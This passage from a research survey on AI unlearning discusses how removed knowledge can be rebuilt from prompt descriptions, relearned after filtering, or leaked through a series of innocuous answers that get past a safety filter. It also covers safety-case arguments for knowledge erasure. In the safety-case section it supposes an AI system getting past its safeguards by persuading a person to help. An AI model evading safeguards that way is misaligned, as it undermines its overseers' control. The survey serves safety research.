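An auditor can easily check that a released model lacks its reserved part, but the remaining weights may still depend on restricted text. In GRAM, the core may have learned from such text directly. In selective gradient masking, text labelled as restricted directly changes only the reserved weights, but these affect the network's errors on unlabelled text, which determine how all the other weights change. Even with perfect labels, deleting the reserved weights therefore doesn't give exactly the model that training without the restricted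 text would have given. Removing adapters from a frozen core does give that result for the texts kept out of the core, and an auditor can confirm it by comparing the released weights with a saved copy of the core.

Of these designs, only an external store lets an auditor check after training that a single fact has been deleted, by searching the store for it. The search covers every entry, but it can't show whether the network's weights also encode the fact. If the developer has also filtered the training data, the auditor can search that data too, and any remaining risk of leakage comes from what the network can infer from documents and entries that don't state the fact.

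## Rebuilding a removed concept from what remains and what a user supplies

After a developer deletes a fact from the training data, the weights and any attached data store, a user can still type the fact, or a description of it, into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this return of removed knowledge "ununlearning" and concludes that even exact unlearning cannot keep a model from helping with a forbidden subject.

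Their example has six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped, and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer forbids the concept "tiger" and removes it perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it keeps "cat" because cats are allowed. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big striped cat and ask about tigers.

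The argument runs as follows:

1. A capable model can learn a concept from a description in its prompt.
2. General knowledge has to stay in the model because permitted tasks depend on it.
3. A user can describe the missing concept in terms of that general knowledge.
4. A model that never saw the concept can therefore reason about it once a user has described it.
5. No unlearning method removes a concept more thoroughly than never training on it, so none avoids the problem.

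Shumailov and colleagues argue for this without experiments. They also exclude privacy, where the aim is to remove one person's data. A user who types someone's record into the prompt already has it.

### Whether a model can use what it is told

Unlearned models sometimes cannot use a fact even when the prompt states it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to models with two and eight billion weights. The models had to forget facts about invented authors, then answer questions about those facts with the relevant passage in the prompt. On the smaller model, the methods lowered scores by 15.5% to 100%. With RMU, scores were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one case the model only repeated a meaningless syllable.

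This is evidence against step 5. A model never trained on the authors could presumably have taken the answer from the text it was given, as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did with scientific abstracts. RMU went further than removal by disrupting the model's processing of the subject.

Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect because a user may legitimately supply a deleted record. They add a training term that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the passage is present. For the three methods they modified, the average score with the passage rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on the smaller model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the larger, while recall without the passage changed by two or three percentage points. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would want to keep the defect, but it would offer protection only as long as the suppression lasts, and other researchers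 have reversed RMU's effects.

The passages in this test contained the answers, so the models only had to read them. Learning something complicated from a prompt is much harder. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,899 tasks that depend on new material, such as the laws of a fictional country. The prompts included this material, which averaged about 10,000 tokens. The best of the ten models tested for the February paper, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. A model without the material solved less than 1%. The average success rate was 11.8% on tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or working within a simulated environment. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods for improving such learning gained little over supplying the whole text.

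Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages are probably out of date. They also say little about tigers, whose definition takes one sentence.

A model that lacks a whole field gets less out of a prompt. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on English text from before 1931, which contains nothing about digital computers. They then showed the models a few Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred attempts per problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter five places forward, the model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow. Some later text had slipped past the date filter, so the models may have known something about the modern world.

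### What the user brings and what the model adds

Someone who can describe a tiger as a big striped cat already knows what a tiger is. The model can add only what follows from combining that description with its remaining knowledge. If the model still contains the fact that cats hunt at night, it can suggest that tigers do too. It cannot work out the name of the tiger in a particular zoo, so the user would have to supply the name and would gain nothing from the model.

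Likewise, a user who supplies p can get h from a model that has kept q and the rule joining p and q, whereas a user who supplies h gains at most some help in applying it. Step 4 is true in both cases, but only the first case leaks h. Measuring the danger therefore requires comparing what the user could do before and after talking to the model.

Step 3 assumes that the user can find a description. If the concept is definable from the remaining vocabulary, a description exists, but a model may not find it unaided. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small models on sums with the digits 1 to 9, then tested them on problems that involved zero. The remaining symbols define zero, for example as 3 − 3. Models with 124 million weights failed, although they had no such trouble when a different digit was missing. They improved substantially after training on tens or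 hundreds of examples with zero, and models that had first learned English needed about half as many. No user explained zero to these models, so the experiment tested only unaided rediscovery. Much larger models might succeed.

In the tiger example, the developer also has more choice than step 2 suggests. Removing "striped" would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Removing "tail" would leave zebras intact, since the example defines them without tails, but would damage the model's knowledge of cats. Whether general knowledge "must" stay therefore depends on which losses the developer judges acceptable, as when an editor had to choose between p and q.

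### Skills that return and details that do not

How much a model can rebuild depends on how closely the missing knowledge is tied to the rest. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) measured this with chess. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must end the attack immediately. One model read complete games but was not trained to predict replies to check. It gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the attack, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. But when there were at least two legal replies, its highest-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% for guessing.

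Other models were trained only on games without any checks, yet they ranked the legal replies to check nearly as well as ordinary models did. They had learned which replies were good from general chess. They mainly lacked the rule that a player must respond to check. A person could state that rule in a sentence, but a chess model cannot take a sentence as input.

Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training. Starting from the most advanced checkpoints, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting a short warm-up on other data. As a control, they trained the models on an arbitrary rule, created by shuffling the labels of the correct moves. The two rules were equally hard for new models, but models already trained on chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data for the arbitrary rule as for the real one.

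Recovery also took less data as general training continued. The amount needed depended on how far an ordinary model at the same stage would have exceeded the required skill level. Each time the odds of success for that model rose by a factor of 2.7, the data needed for recovery fell about tenfold in chess and on web text. A model with seven billion weights regained the programming language Rust in a similar way after its developers filtered Rust out of the training text. If this pattern holds for hazardous skills, a filter that works for one generation of models will be easier to undo in the next. Marosi and Antal used only harmless subjects, and their models relearned through training, which someone with only chat access cannot do.

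Teaching through conversation may also restore some knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a second model coached unlearned models on a programming topic through several rounds of dialogue. The paper reports that the relearned models did much better than the unlearned ones but still worse than the original, and that this remaining gap was wider when the models had unlearned 30–50% of the material.

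Removal therefore protects an arbitrary detail better than a skill that general competence supports. A birthday or a password is a good target if no other document contains it. Barez and colleagues reach a similar view. They consider privacy the most promising application of unlearning because the data are specific and identifiable, and they warn that a model that has lost one method may reach the same result by another. Hazardous knowledge probably includes both arbitrary details and skills of this kind. If a harmful task depends on an arbitrary detail that a developer can identify, that detail is a better target for removal than the whole subject.

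### Measuring leakage over many answers

A user can learn h without ever receiving a harmful answer, by combining harmless ones. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this as a change in what the questioner believes. Let P₀ be the probability that the questioner gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before the conversation, and P₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

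P₁ × log(P₁/P₀).

The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown, and the factor P₁ gives more weight to cases where the questioner ends up confident. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and one from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold. With logarithms to base 2, the leakage is 2.85 bits in the first case but only 0.03 in the second, because the questioner still knows almost nothing.

Suppose again that p and q are independent facts, each with a probability of one half. Confirming p raises the probability of h from one quarter to one half, which leaks 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Confirming q as well makes h certain and brings the total leakage to 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the model instead answers that p is false, the measure counts no leakage, because the answer makes the questioner less confident in the dangerous conclusion.

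Glukhov and colleagues tested WMDP questions that a safety filter had classed as unsafe. They found that a small model learned more from a series of innocuous answers than from a standard jailbreak, and the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. A larger model behind the filter supplied the answers, each of which could pass as harmless even though the series as a whole was harmful.

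To limit leakage, Glukhov and colleagues require that the expected leakage from any single answer be at most ε. This has to hold for every question and for every questioner in a stated collection of prior beliefs. They prove that k answers then leak at most

kε + D,

where D accounts for dependence between the answers. According to the paper, D is zero if the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

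The leakage limit depends on which prior beliefs the collection includes. If it contains only the questioner who starts out knowing nothing about p or q, and the model answers only these two questions, always with a yes, then ε can be 0.5. The formula then gives a limit of 1 bit for the two answers, but they leak 2. The limit is correct in this example only if the collection also includes someone who already knows p. For that person, confirming q raises h from one half to certainty and leaks 1 bit, so ε must be at least 1 and the limit becomes 2 bits. A developer who leaves out partly informed users will underestimate the leakage, but including every conceivable user would bring back Dwork's problem with unlimited outside knowledge.

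Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that meets the limit for single answers. It passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where

t = min(ε/worst-case leakage, 1).

The worst case is the largest expected leakage that one uncensored answer could cause. Like a censor's refusal, the blank must reveal nothing by itself. If a blank is worth nothing to an ordinary user, the mechanism leaves the affected answers with a fraction t of their original value.

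The mechanism becomes much less useful when users can ask many questions. Suppose one answer can leak 1 bit and the developer wants to limit the total leakage from twenty answers to half a bit, with D = 0. Then ε is 0.025, and the mechanism blanks 39 answers out of 40. It would treat a student asking about p the same way as someone trying to derive h.

A different mechanism might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on how useful any mechanism can be. An honest user can learn a lot only if the dangerous answer does not largely determine what they want to know, or if the model's reply pushes a malicious user towards a harmless conclusion. The model can still fully answer questions about unrelated subjects.

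### Removal claims in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) assesses how much various arguments could contribute to a safety case for advanced AI. In its version of the knowledge-erasure argument, the developer removes dangerous facts by filtering or unlearning, then keeps checking whether the system has relearned them. If it has, the developer resets its memory or erases the facts again.

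They rate the argument on three scales, both in a summary and in the accompanying text. Practicality is "moderate" in the summary and "moderate - strong" in the text. Maximum strength, meaning how much confidence the argument could ever give, is "moderate" in the summary and "weak - moderate" in the text. Scalability, meaning how well the argument would work for very powerful systems, is "strong" in both.

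The rating for strength is low because many ways to cause harm require no particular fact. For example, an AI system might get past its safeguards by persuading a person to help, and developers may be unable to remove that skill without damaging general reasoning. Clymer and colleagues therefore conclude that developers must combine knowledge erasure with other arguments. An obvious addition is monitoring inputs and outputs, which is close to the content filtering that Shumailov and colleagues call for. They expect filtering to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

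The high rating for scalability assumes that some tasks depend on arbitrary details. For example, some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowing certain things about the target server, however capable the attacker is. This fits the chess results, in which general ability helped much less with an arbitrary rule. But the argument fails if a user or a search engine supplies the missing detail.

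Clymer and colleagues class knowledge erasure as a control argument, so it assumes the developer keeps the weights secure. For a model with open weights, the developer would need what they call an inability argument, which involves showing that the system fails at test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, even after it is fine-tuned on those test tasks. Most unlearned models would probably not meet this standard, because they relearn removed knowledge quickly. Models trained on filtered data have a better chance, though the developer would also have to test them with relevant documents in the prompt.

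Such a claim also has to be rechecked over time. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. Even an update that improves only a model's general ability would be a reason to test again, since Marosi and Antal's results suggest that it could make the missing skill easier to restore.
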